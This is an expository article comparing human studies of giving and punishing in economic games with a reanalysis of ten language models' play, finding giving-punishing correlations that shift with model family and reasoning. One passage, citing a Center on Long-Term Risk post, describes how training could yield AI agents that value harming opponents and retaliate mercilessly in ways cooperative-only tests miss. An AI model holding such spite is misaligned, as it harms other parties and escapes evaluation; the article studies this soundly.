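# Testing whether generosity and retaliation vary independently in language models

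## The question and the games used to study it

Economic games are short decision problems with fixed rules and payoffs, usually in money or points. Economists and psychologists use them to observe how people share, cooperate and take revenge when each choice means giving something up. Researchers now give the same games to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A prompt describes the rules, and the model's reply counts as its move.

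Generosity here means giving up some of one's own payoff to raise another player's. Retaliation means harming a player in response to that player's harmful or unfair act. The question is whether a model's generosity helps predict how it retaliates. Among people, it seems to help very little. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* compared game players in Norway and the United States and found no overall correlation between prosocial behaviour and punishment. The question is still open for language models.

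### Six games

The dictator game is the simplest. One player, the dictator, starts with 100 points and decides how many to give to a recipient, who starts with none. A dictator who gives 30 keeps 70, and the recipient gets 30. Because the recipient cannot respond, neither fear of retaliation nor hope of reward can explain the gift, which makes this game the cleanest measure of generosity.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players start with 10 points each and choose at the same time whether to keep them or send them to the other player. The experimenter triples every transfer. Each player ends with 30 points if both send and 10 if both keep. If only one sends, the sender ends with nothing and the keeper with 40. Keeping (defection) always earns a player 10 points more than sending (cooperation), whatever the other does, but two defectors do worse than two cooperators. A player may defect because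 they expect the other to defect, so cooperation is a less clear sign of generosity than a gift in the dictator game.

The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a version played by students around the world. Each of four members starts with 20 tokens, and every token put into a common project pays 0.4 tokens to each member. If everyone contributes everything, each earns 32. If one member keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs, this free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. Half of the experiment added a second stage, in which a member could spend one token to remove three from another. A contributor who spends 5 tokens to punish the free rider drops from 24 to 19 and reduces the free rider's earnings from 44 to 29.

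The ultimatum game assigns giving and punishing to different players. A proposer suggests a split of 100 points, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who rejects an offer of 20 therefore punishes the proposer, giving up 20 points to deprive the proposer of 80. The offer is a weaker measure of generosity than a gift in the dictator game, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection will also offer a decent share.

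Two further games isolate punishment. In one, second-party punishment, the victim is the punisher. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes a version for language models in which both players start with 100 points and may give 50 to the other, who receives double. The model is told that it gave and its partner did not, which leaves the model with 50 points and the partner with 200. The model can then do nothing, or remove 30 of the partner's points by giving up 1 of its own for every 5 removed. Punishing leaves the model with 44 points and the partner with 170.

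Third-party punishment gives the same choice to an onlooker. The model and two other participants each hold 100 points, and the model can again spend 6 points to remove 30 from one of the others, this time for a wrong it did not suffer. Fehr and Fischbacher's *Third-party punishment and social norms* found that almost two-thirds of human onlookers in the laboratory paid to punish a player who had violated a norm of fair division.

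### Punishment, withdrawal and spite

All of these games let one player leave another worse off, but they do not all measure the same thing. Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's. In *Punishment*, a review of the human and animal evidence, Raihani and Bshary (2019) use the word only for acts that leave the punisher worse off, at least for a time, because withholding benefits from a cheat is comparatively easy to explain, while accepting a loss to harm another is a puzzle.

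Withdrawal of cooperation means defecting after the other player has defected. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a player who expects another defection earns 10 by keeping and nothing by sending, so withdrawal is the better move. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, retaliates only by withdrawing. A model that plays it stops giving to a defector, but this doesn't show that the model would give up some of its own payoff to harm the defector. In a group, however, a cooperator who withdraws to avoid exploitation also loses the gains from working with everyone else, as Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) point out in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*.

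Antisocial punishment is costly punishment of players who cooperated. Herrmann and colleagues counted punishment as antisocial if the target had contributed at least as much as the punisher. In some of their 16 participant pools, people punished such targets as harshly as they punished free riders. Part of this was revenge, since players who had received more punishment in one round gave more antisocial punishment in the next. The term is defined by what the target contributed, whatever the punisher's motive, so a free rider who punishes a cooperator for fining him is both punishing antisocially and retaliating.

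Spite, by contrast, is defined by its motive, which is to harm another player for its own sake. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, a 2023 post by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton for the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls an agent spiteful if it has an intrinsic motive, at least under some conditions, to frustrate what others want. This definition includes general ill will, hostility to a particular group, and vengefulness towards those who have done wrong. It excludes punishment used only as a means to an end, such as making a cheat behave better next time.

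*The pleasure of being nasty* (Abbink and Sadrieh, 2009) introduced the joy-of-destruction game, which experimenters use to look for ill will. Two players each receive an endowment and can destroy part of the other's, but gain nothing by doing so. Players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions when they had no fear of retaliation, because chance might also wipe out the victim's money and so hide who was responsible. When the victim could see who had done it, the rate was 8.5%. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews the research that followed. Some players also destroy money because they expect their partner to do the same. Experiments that let only one player destroy remove that motive, and their destruction rates range from zero to about 15%.

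Jeon and Mago also write the possible motives into a single equation. Rearranged as the net gain from destroying over leaving the other player alone, it reads:

gain = −c + Δs + α + βδ + r

Here c is the price of the act, and Δs is the change in the player's satisfaction with its standing relative to the other player. The term α is pleasure in the act itself, βδ is pleasure in the amount of damage δ, and r is the wish to answer harm that the other player has done or seems about to do. General ill will is represented by α and β, and retaliation by r. A player destroys when the total is above zero. A single harmful act therefore shows only that the total was positive, and any of several terms could have made it so.

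In a transcript in *neuralFOMO* (2025), a study of envy-like choices, the model Qwen-3-30B cooperates at first, but after its opponent makes an aggressive move, it gives up four points to lower the opponent's score. The paper classes this as spite and envy, but it could also be retaliation, since the opponent's aggressive move came first. To distinguish between these explanations, an experimenter has to also offer the model the same harmful option without the provocation.

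### Three possible answers

Suppose an experimenter measures how many of 100 points each of five models gives away in the dictator game, and how often each gives up points to punish a player who has cheated it. The table shows invented results for three scenarios. Each model gives away the same amount in all three.

| Model | Points given | Punishes (world 1) | Punishes (world 2) | Punishes (world 3) |
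|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | 50% | 60% |
| B | 20 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| C | 30 | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| D | 40 | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| E | 50 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Correlation | | +0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

A correlation, written r (unrelated to the r in the equation above), measures how closely two scores move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. To calculate it, each model's distance from the average on one score is multiplied by its distance on the other. The products are then added up and divided by the largest sum possible for scores this spread out. In world 1, model A gives 20 points less than average and punishes 20 percentage points less often, so its product is +400. The five models' products add up to 800 out of a possible 1,000, so r is 0.8. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, here 64%. The average model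 gives 30 points and punishes 40% of the time in every world, so averages cannot show whether generosity and retaliation vary independently, however precisely they are measured.

The theory of strong reciprocity predicts World 1. Bowles and Gintis (1998) define strong reciprocity as a readiness to obey a shared norm and punish those who break it, even where self-interest cannot justify doing so. They distinguish it from weak reciprocity, such as tit-for-tat, which self-interest can explain. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, explain why the same people would be expected to both cooperate and punish. Punishing a free rider is itself a contribution to a public good, because the punisher bears the cost while the whole group gains if the free rider reforms. Anyone who refuses to contribute tokens should therefore leave the punishing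 to others too. Several formal models build in this link by giving each person a single number for reciprocity; people whose number is zero neither cooperate nor punish unless doing so is in their self-interest.

In world 2, generosity and retaliation are separate dispositions. Weber and colleagues point to a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt that also allows for this, with one parameter for disliking having less than others and another for disliking having more. A player who dislikes only having less will contribute nothing and still pay to reduce the earnings of someone who came out ahead. A correlation near zero supports this reading only if both scores are reliable, meaning that repeated measurements give similar results, because noise in either score also pulls the correlation toward zero.

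World 3, where givers forgive, follows from plain altruism. If a player values each point of another player's payoff at w of its own points, giving up 1 point so that the other receives 2 changes its satisfaction by −1 + 2w, which is positive when w is above 1/2. Giving up 1 point to remove 3 from the other changes it by −1 − 3w, which is positive only when w is below −1/3. No fixed w allows both, so a player who gives and punishes must value others differently depending on how they have behaved, which amounts to strong reciprocity. World 3 is quite plausible for language models, because training a model to be helpful and avoid harm could both raise its giving and lower its punishing.

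### Why the answer depends on what one compares

A correlation is measured across a set of units, and for language models there are at least three kinds. The units can be different models, personas (characters or attitudes that a prompt assigns to one model), or checkpoints (saved states of a model at different points in its training, including its fine-tuned versions). The three comparisons can give different results.

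Computer simulations by Krasnow and colleagues show that cooperation and punishment can be correlated across populations but not among the agents within them. Each agent had two independent probabilities, one of cooperating and one of punishing free riders, and both could evolve over 10,000 generations. Across 6,000 runs, average cooperation and average punishment correlated at 0.51, because the benefit of cooperating varied between runs and higher benefits raised both probabilities. Within a population, where all agents faced the same benefits, the correlation was zero on average.

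A developer's training methods could have the same effect on language models that the benefits had in the simulations. If one company trains hard for agreeableness and another does not, their models may differ in both giving and punishing, even though nothing inside any single model links the two. A prompt that tells a model to act as a saint may produce both gifts and forgiveness because the two usually appear together in its training texts, and the resulting correlation across personas would reflect a stereotype. Comparing checkpoints addresses a more practical question, whether training that changes one behaviour also changes the other. A claim that generosity and retaliation are separate in language models is therefore incomplete without the unit of comparison, such as models, personas or checkpoints.

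### What hangs on it

If generosity closely predicted retaliation, a developer could test one and infer the other. If the two vary independently, an evaluation that scores only cooperation will miss retaliation. In world 2, model D gives 40 points, more than all but one of the other models, and also punishes most often.

Macé and colleagues explain that developers should care whether an agent values harm to its opponent, because such an agent minds a destructive conflict less and values victory more, so it has less reason to settle. They suggest that training could produce such an agent by ranking systems against one another, since hurting a rival improves one's own rank, or by having the agent imitate people who retaliate when it does them no good. They also describe how harshness could go unnoticed if training in games with several agents settles on a policy of cooperating until the first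 defection and punishing without mercy afterwards. As long as everyone cooperates, the punishment never happens, so training never corrects it. A test with only cooperative partners would not reveal it either.

The best retaliation score is not necessarily zero. Macé and colleagues want AI systems to punish uncooperative behaviour sometimes, because punishment can deter it. They also think a system known for having little spite could get worse offers from its competitors, though they expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may not be able to tell how spiteful a system is. They want to prevent punishment motivated by a wish to hurt the wrongdoer, and they call for tests that distinguish it from punishment meant to deter.

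## How giving and punishing go together in people

The closest human precedent is a 2014 study by Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable*. They recruited more than 1,400 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and had them play one-shot games with strangers. They measured giving with the dictator game, the public goods game and the trust game. In the trust game, a sender may pass money to a receiver, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver decides how much to return. They measured punishment with the ultimatum game, a second-party punishment game and a third-party punishment game, and competitiveness with an auction.

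People who gave more in one giving game tended to give more in the others, and the researchers called this general tendency the "cooperative phenotype." Punishing formed a separate dimension that did not correlate with giving, and the researchers concluded that it may not come from the same altruistic motive.

The readiness to give also lasted. Among participants who played again, on average 124 days later, early choices predicted later ones about as well as choices in one giving game predicted choices in another. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype* reports that people who had given nothing in both the dictator and public goods games later cooperated at 21% of the maximum, compared with roughly 50% for partial givers and about 60% for people who had given everything.

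The same paper repeated the analysis on a Norwegian panel recruited from the population register. Gifts in the dictator game correlated at 0.22 with contributions to the public good. Choices in the prisoner's dilemma correlated more weakly, at 0.13 with public goods contributions and 0.05 with dictator gifts, perhaps because a yes-or-no choice carries less information than an amount. When people played a second dictator game about four months later, their two gifts correlated at only 0.25. The second game included a threat of punishment, which may have changed what people gave, but the low correlation still suggests that single decisions are noisy. In other samples, dictator gifts and public goods contributions correlated at 0.31 in the United States, 0.13 in Austria and 0.12 in Sweden.

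Norwegian participants could also reduce the payoff of whichever of three randomly chosen players had kept the most. Their punishment correlated at 0.04 with gifts in the first dictator game, 0.05 with public goods contributions and 0.04 with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This result is limited because punishing was free, so it was not costly punishment in the sense used here, and because the samples were small. The first correlation is based on 211 people, so the data are compatible with a true correlation as high as 0.17.

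One Norwegian result is an exception to this pattern. Punishment correlated at 0.27 with giving in the second dictator game, where players faced the threat of punishment. One explanation in the paper is that people who meant to punish expected others to do the same and gave more to protect themselves, in which case the correlation would reflect caution more than kindness.

In *Cooperative and conformist behavioural preferences predict the dual dimensions of political ideology* (2023), Claessens, Sibley and colleagues gave 991 New Zealanders nearly the same games as the 2014 study, but replaced the auction with two coordination games in which a contribution pays off only if everyone contributes. They too found one general preference for cooperating and another for punishing.

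Theorists of strong reciprocity had attributed both prosocial behaviour and the rejection of unfair ultimatum offers to a single preference for fairness. Yamagishi and colleagues (2012) tested that assumption in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game* and found no correlation between rejecting unfair offers and prosocial behaviour in other games, including the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma.

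### Separate clusters in a representative sample

The most detailed set of correlations comes from *Econographics* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023), which measured 21 economic behaviours, eight of them social, by paying a representative sample of 1,000 American adults to make choices. To measure punishment, the study showed each participant a trust game in which the sender had handed over everything and the receiver had returned nothing. The participant could spend points to reduce the receiver's payoff, and points from a separate stock to reduce the sender's. Reducing the sender's payoff counted as antisocial punishment because the sender had cooperated fully.

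| | Dictator gift | Sending in the trust game | Returning in the trust game | Punishing the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending in the trust game | 0.60 | | | |
| Returning in the trust game | 0.34 | 0.49 | | |
| Punishing the receiver | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.08 | |
| Punishing the sender | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.43 |

The "returning" row shows how much people returned when the sender had sent the maximum. The amount they returned after receiving the minimum correlated with this at 0.86 and had almost the same correlations with the other behaviours. All the correlations among giving behaviours are at least 0.34, and the two punishments correlate at 0.43, but no correlation between giving and punishing exceeds 0.08. The standard errors of the correlations between giving and punishing are around 0.05, so a true value of 0.1 remains possible but 0.3 does not.

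Chapman and colleagues then ran a principal components analysis, which looks for a few weighted sums of the variables that capture as much of their variation as possible. Three components accounted for 68% of the variation in the eight social behaviours. They named the first generosity and the second punishment. Giving in the dictator game had a weight of 0.40 on generosity and 0.02 on punishment, while punishing the receiver had weights of 0.07 and 0.64. The third component combined a dislike of having less than another person with a dislike of having more.

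That third component is a problem for how Fehr and Schmidt's model explains the separate dispositions. If people punished because they dislike having less, that dislike should correlate with punishment, but its correlation with punishing the receiver was 0.04. Onlookers may have other reasons to punish than victims do. Still, the finding that giving and punishing are separate doesn't depend on this explanation.

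The researchers measured many behaviours twice to correct for measurement error, but they measured dictator giving, sending and both punishments only once. Noise could therefore have weakened the correlations between giving and punishing. It is unlikely to have hidden a strong one, because these same measures of giving correlated well with each other, as did those of punishing. However, both punishments concerned the same observed game, which may have raised the correlation between them.

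### Who the punishers punish

If people punished out of concern for the group, they would punish those who contribute too little and spare those who contribute a lot. Eriksson, Cownden and colleagues (2014), in *'Altruistic' and 'Antisocial' Punishers are One and the Same*, tested this with data that Herrmann and colleagues had collected from 1,120 people in 16 cities. Groups of four had played ten rounds of the public goods game without punishment and then ten with it, so the first ten rounds show how much each person contributed before anyone had reason to fear a fine.

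Eriksson and colleagues labelled each contribution low, median or high by comparing it with the group's median in that round. Players used 46% of their opportunities to punish low contributors, 18% of those to punish high contributors and 8% of those to punish median contributors. The researchers then calculated how closely players' rank on one behaviour matched their rank on another within each group of four, and averaged the results. Across 247 groups, the average correlation between contributions in the rounds without punishment and punishing low contributors was −0.01. A correlation among four people is very noisy, but averaging over this many groups makes the estimate precise to within about 0.07.

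Punishing low contributors correlated with punishing high contributors in all 16 cities, at 0.29 on average, ranging from 0.06 in Athens to 0.65 in Riyadh. Groups that often punished low contributors raised their contributions more once punishment became possible, while punishment of high contributors was associated with smaller increases or with decreases. Readiness to punish was therefore partly a trait of the person, regardless of how the punishment affected the group.

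In a new experiment with 160 participants in Sweden, players chose their own contributions in half of the rounds. In the other half, another group member, the "vicarious donor", decided how much of a player's money to contribute. The donor gained from a high contribution without paying for it, while the player would have earned more by keeping the money. Groups contributed a lot under this rule, and players often punished their donors for contributing so much.

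Even players who appeared to punish in defense of cooperation seem to have punished whoever cost them money, which is closer to retaliation. When everyone chose for themselves, these players had punished low contributors at least once and had never punished high ones. Under the new rule, 60% of them punished a donor at least once for contributing too much on their behalf, and only 37% did so for contributing too little.

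The Swedish experiment also reproduced the earlier correlations. Punishing low contributors correlated at 0.41 with punishing high contributors and at 0.09 with contributing when there was no punishment. Punishment under one rule correlated at 0.30 with punishment under the other, which is especially useful because the two rules created different incentives.

Eriksson and colleagues argue that confusion doesn't explain why players punished high contributors. People who don't understand the punishment button might press it at random, but then they would have punished median contributors as often as high ones, and players punished high contributors more than twice as often. Confused players also wouldn't have switched their targets so sharply when the rule changed.

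### The case for a single trait

Many earlier experiments seemed to link giving with punishing. In public goods games with punishment, the players who contributed were usually also the ones who fined free riders, and researchers interpreted this as strong reciprocity. Weber and colleagues note that several evolutionary models assumed this link by leaving out the fourth possible type, people who punish but do not cooperate.

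A contribution in such a game has several possible causes. As in the prisoner's dilemma, people may contribute little because they expect others to do the same, and selfish players may contribute a lot because they fear being fined. People also mostly punish those who gave less than they did, so a player who gives a lot has more people to punish. Each of these could link contributing with punishing without any shared disposition.

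In *Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans*, Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2021) made a minority of their 420 participants immune to punishment but still able to punish others. In earlier experiments, players who feared punishment were usually also surrounded by cooperators, which mixed the two influences. The immune players were surrounded by cooperators but had no punishment to fear. On average they learned to stop cooperating, but they often kept punishing others, which Burton-Chellew and Guérin call punishing "hypocritically". A single trait for cooperating and punishing would not produce this behavior.

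Weber and colleagues measured the disposition to cooperate before the punishment game began. Each participant stated how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the rest of the group, so their expectations about others could not affect the answer. The researchers classed people who gave more when others gave more as conditional cooperators, and those who always gave nothing as free riders. Participants then played the public goods game with punishment once, in new groups, so punishers could not benefit later from punishing someone.

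In the first study, with 184 students, the classification predicted behaviour well when no punishment was possible. Conditional cooperators contributed 7.4 of their 20 tokens on average, and free riders contributed 1.9. When punishment was possible, free riders contributed nearly as much as the others and punished at least as often. Among participants who met someone who had contributed less than they had, 57% of free riders and 44% of conditional cooperators paid to punish. This comparison included only 46 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

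A second study, with 272 participants, varied how much punishment took from its target. For some players, each unit spent on punishment removed three from the target. For others it removed only one, so punishing did not change the gap between punisher and target.

| Effect of spending one unit | Free riders who punished | Conditional cooperators who punished |
|---|---|---|
| Target loses 3 | 71% | 60% |
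| Target loses 1 | 39% | 29% |

Free riders again punished slightly more often, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both types punished less when punishment could not narrow the gap, but many still did it, so a dislike of having less cannot be their only motive. Both types got angrier, in much the same way, the further another player's contribution fell below their own. Weber and colleagues conclude that nobody likes being exploited, including the people who are willing to exploit others.

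The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that avoids most of the same confounds. Albrecht, Kube and Traxler (2018), in *Cooperation and Norm Enforcement*, classified 628 participants in Bonn as conditional cooperators or free riders by nearly the same method. They then showed each participant eleven sets of contributions by the three other group members. One set was real and the other ten were hypothetical, but participants did not know which was which, so they had reason to take every set seriously. For each person, the researchers fitted a line to the 30 decisions about hypothetical contributions:

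punishment = α + β × (20 − the target's contribution)

People with a clearly positive β punished more as the target gave less, and counted as pro-social punishers. They made up 47% of the sample, and another 40% never punished anyone.

Here the two dispositions went together to some degree. Of the 382 conditional cooperators, 55% were pro-social punishers, compared with 32% of the 130 free riders. With both classifications coded as 0 or 1, the correlation is about 0.2. Conditional cooperation was linked more to whether people punished at all than to how strongly they punished. Among conditional cooperators who punished, the steepness of cooperation and of punishment correlated at only 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

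The two experiments may disagree partly because they counted different free riders. Weber and colleagues compared only people who had met someone contributing less than they did, which excluded free riders who gave nothing in the punishment game. Albrecht and colleagues kept all free riders, and over 90% of their pro-social punishers based their punishment on how far others fell below their own contribution. A free rider who gave nothing had nobody below them to punish, which would lower the share of punishers among free riders. This possible explanation doesn't justify treating the correlation of 0.2 as zero.

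Overall, the evidence is against a single trait underlying both giving and punishing. In their review, Raihani and Bshary also conclude that several lines of evidence refute the prediction that punishers should be cooperators. A weak positive link remains possible, particularly between being willing to cooperate and being willing to punish at all.

### What a correlation near zero can hide

A correlation measures only straight-line relationships, so it can miss one that changes direction. Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014) found such a relationship in two large experiments that combined the ultimatum and dictator games, reported in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*. One group of people who rejected low offers shared fairly as dictators, while the other group was spiteful and kept the money.

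Giving and rejecting can be related even when the correlation between them is zero. Suppose a third of players give nothing as dictators, a third give 25 points and a third give 50, and that 60%, 20% and 60% of these groups, respectively, reject a low offer. The correlation is exactly zero, yet players who give 25 points are only a third as likely to reject the offer as the others. A correlation near zero should therefore be reported with a plot of the data.

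The correlations above compare individuals, and Eriksson and colleagues compared them only with members of their own group, which removed all differences between cities. But Albrecht and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Henrich and others that compared whole societies. It examined third-party punishment in 15 populations and found that those with more costly punishment also behaved more altruistically. The simulations by Krasnow and colleagues showed the same contrast. If each language model resembles a society more than a person, because its training draws on the writing of many people, a positive correlation across models would not necessarily contradict the findings about individuals.

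### The numerical target

The human results for individuals give three figures to compare with a language-model study.

| Correlation between | Range in people | Main sources | Working target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two giving behaviours | 0.05 to 0.31 in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*; 0.34 to 0.86 in *Econographics* | Norway, Sweden, Austria, United States | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Two punishing behaviours | 0.29 to 0.43 | Eriksson and colleagues; Chapman and colleagues | 0.3 to 0.4 |
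| Giving and punishing | −0.05 to 0.09 in most studies; about 0.2 in Albrecht and colleagues | All of the above except Sweden and Austria | −0.05 to 0.1 |

The last row leaves out the Norwegian figure of 0.27 because the threat of punishment could have produced it. The ranges are only a rough guide to size, since they mix correlations across whole samples with correlations averaged over groups of four. The target range for punishing is the least secure because most of its figures compare two targets within one game. The safest single value is the correlation of 0.30 that Eriksson and colleagues found between two sets of rules.

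If one trait lay behind every game, and the games differed only in how much noise they added, the correlation between a giving game and a punishing game would equal the square root of the product of the two within-set correlations. That is √(0.2 × 0.3), or about 0.24, at the low end of the targets and √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.45, at the high end. Most human studies find less than 0.1. Albrecht and colleagues found 0.2, which is close to the lower figure and so is the most serious evidence for a single trait. A language-model study that found values near zero in all three rows would not have reproduced the human pattern, because people are fairly consistent within giving and within punishing.

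## The closest existing data: ten models in three giving and three punishing games

In November 2025, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado presented *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* at EMNLP, a natural language processing conference. Their study is a close counterpart to the 2014 study of the cooperative phenotype in humans. They adapted that study's games into prompts and had ten models play three giving games and three punishing games.

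Li and Shirado tested whether models become less cooperative when they reason, meaning that they work through intermediate steps before answering. They used one reasoning and one non-reasoning version from each of five model families. A family is a group of models from one developer that share data, a base model or training methods. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, the two versions are the same model with "extended thinking" switched on or off. For the OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek families, they are separately released models.

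Each model played each game 100 times. The system prompt told the model only that it was taking part in a study and should read the instructions carefully.

The dictator, second-party and third-party games followed the rules set out in the first section. In the third-party game, the wrongdoer had gained 30 points by taking 50 from someone else. In the prisoner's dilemma, which replaced the human study's trust game, each player could keep 100 points or give them all to the other, who received double. In the public goods game, four players each kept or contributed 100 points, and every contribution returned 50 points to each player. In the ultimatum game, the model named the lowest offer it would accept, and a higher minimum counted as more punishment.

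| Model | Dictator gift (points) | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | Public goods: contributes | Lowest offer accepted (points) | Second-party: punishes | Third-party: punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95% | 96% | 10.0 | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0 | 16% | 20% | 6.8 | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 96% | 100% | 9.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7 | 3% | 2% | 7.6 | 74% | 81% |
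| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 3% | 23% | 10.0 | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6 | 0% | 0% | 21.9 | 79% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 100% | 99% | 20.1 | 92% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 32.1 | 96% | 93% | 22.1 | 74% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.0 | 100% | 64% | 27.5 | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 9.9 | 0% | 0% | 21.2 | 57% | 59% |

### What reasoning changed

In all five model families, the reasoning version gave less than its counterpart in all three giving games. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini's cooperation dropped from 96% to 3% and Qwen's from 100% to zero, while Claude's dropped by only four percentage points.

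Reasoning has a less consistent effect on punishment. The reasoning version punished less in 11 of the 15 comparisons, including all five in the second-party game. The four exceptions are DeepSeek and Claude, each in the ultimatum and third-party games. According to the paper's abstract, reasoning reduces both cooperation and norm enforcement, but the results section has a more cautious conclusion, that the effect on punishment varies with the game and the model.

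In an earlier version of the paper, Li and Shirado offer a possible explanation, which they did not test, for why reasoning might reduce giving. Training with human feedback emphasises cooperative answers, while some reasoning techniques go back to programs built to beat people at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss.

A separate experiment on GPT-4o gives better evidence that reasoning itself lowers cooperation, because the model stayed the same and only the prompt changed. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of public goods games when it answered directly, but in only 33% when the prompt made it reason in 15 steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again reduced contributions by 58%. The experiment didn't include a punishing game, so it can't show whether these prompts would also have reduced punishment.

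### Correlations across the ten models

The paper compares the two versions within each family and does not report a correlation between giving and punishing. The correlations below are new calculations from its published results, with each model counted as one data point.

| | Dictator | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Ultimatum | Second-party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.54 | | | | |
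| Public goods | 0.57 | 0.96 | | | |
| Ultimatum | −0.29 | 0.27 | 0.10 | | |
| Second-party | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.42 | |
| Third-party | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

The average correlation is 0.69 among the giving games, 0.42 among the punishing games and 0.24 between the two sets. If a single trait explained behavior in all six games, the correlation between the sets would be about √(0.69 × 0.42), or 0.54. The observed correlation is lower, so at first sight the models resemble people.

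The two measures closest to the question are dictator giving and second-party punishment. Their correlation is 0.04, almost exactly the human figure, but with only ten models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.60 to 0.65. Even that interval assumes the models are independent, when they actually come in five related pairs.

With 100 trials, GPT-4o's punishment rate of 13% is accurate to within about 7 percentage points for that exact prompt, so random variation between trials isn't the main problem. More trials would make each model's score more precise but would not increase the number of models.

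### Two opposite relations that cancel

The 0.04 depends on how far each model's scores are from the average in both games, with scores written as shares between 0 and 1. On average, the models give 0.378 in the dictator game and punish at a rate of 0.679 in the second-party game. GPT-4o gives 0.118 more than average and punishes 0.549 less, so the product of its two differences is −0.065. Qwen with thinking on is below average on both, by 0.279 and 0.109, so its product is +0.030. The ten products add up to 0.016, which is very small given how widely the scores vary.

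Each model's distance from the overall average has two parts: its distance from its family's average, and the family's distance from the overall average. The sum of products splits in the same way:

Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) = Σ(x − x_f)(y − y_f) + Σ(x_f − x̄)(y_f − ȳ)

Here x is a model's giving and y its punishing, x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all ten models, and x_f and y_f are the averages for the model's family. The sums run over all ten models. The mixed terms are zero because the differences from a family's average add up to zero within that family.

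Google's two models illustrate the first part. Their family averages are 0.385 for giving and 0.87 for punishing. Gemini 2.0 Flash is 0.088 above the giving average and 0.13 above the punishing average, and the Thinking version is below them by the same amounts, so each model contributes +0.011. For the second part, OpenAI's family averages are 0.458 for giving and 0.085 for punishing. These are 0.080 above and 0.594 below the overall averages, so each of OpenAI's two models contributes −0.048.

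The squared distances needed for the correlations split in the same way:

| | Sum of products | Sum of squares, giving | Sum of squares, punishing | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within families | 0.124 | 0.125 | 0.136 | 0.95 |
| Between family averages | −0.108 | 0.026 | 0.894 | −0.72 |
| All ten models | 0.016 | 0.151 | 1.030 | 0.04 |

Each correlation is the sum of products divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Within a model family, the version that gives more also punishes more, but families that give more on average punish less on average. The within-family and between-family sums of products nearly cancel, so giving and punishing look unrelated in a correlation across all ten models.

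In the table, about 83% of the variation in giving is within model families, between the reasoning and non-reasoning versions. But about 87% of the variation in second-party punishment is between families, mostly because OpenAI's two models rarely punish and the other eight usually do.

The negative relation between families depends entirely on OpenAI. Without its two models, the correlation is +0.98 across the remaining four family averages and 0.95 across the remaining eight models. Leaving out Qwen as well, whose two versions differ the most, still gives 0.88 across six models. Nothing in the study justifies excluding OpenAI, so 0.95 is no more correct than the 0.04 found with OpenAI included. But a correlation that changes this much when one developer is removed can't support a general claim that generosity and retaliation are separate in language models.

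### What the correlation within families means

The within-family correlation of 0.95 also needs some care because, with two models per family, it depends mostly on whether giving and punishing change in the same direction. Both fell with reasoning in all five families. With falls of this average size, the correlation would have been about 0.75 even if the sizes of the two falls had been unrelated.

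A stricter test is whether the families that cut giving more also cut punishment more. Across the five families, the sizes of the two falls correlate at 0.81. Without Qwen, which had the largest fall in both, the correlation is only 0.23. Reasoning models both gave less and punished a partner less, but the data provide little evidence on whether the sizes of the two changes are linked.

Switching on thinking reduced both giving and second-party punishment in Claude and Qwen. Claude's average gift fell from 41 to 32 points and its punishment from 92% to 74%. Qwen's average gift fell from 50 to 10 points and its punishment from 96% to 57%. Each comparison uses one model with thinking on and off, so differences between separately trained models can't explain these drops. An experimenter who mixes models with thinking on and off could find a strong positive correlation between giving and punishment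 that comes entirely from this setting.

Such a correlation need not reflect strong reciprocity. Giving and punishing both use up the model's own points, so reasoning that draws attention to its earnings could reduce both. But pure self-interest doesn't explain all the results. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, yet it gave up points to punish 79% of the time as a victim and every time as an onlooker. In this it resembles the human free riders who punished others for failing to contribute.

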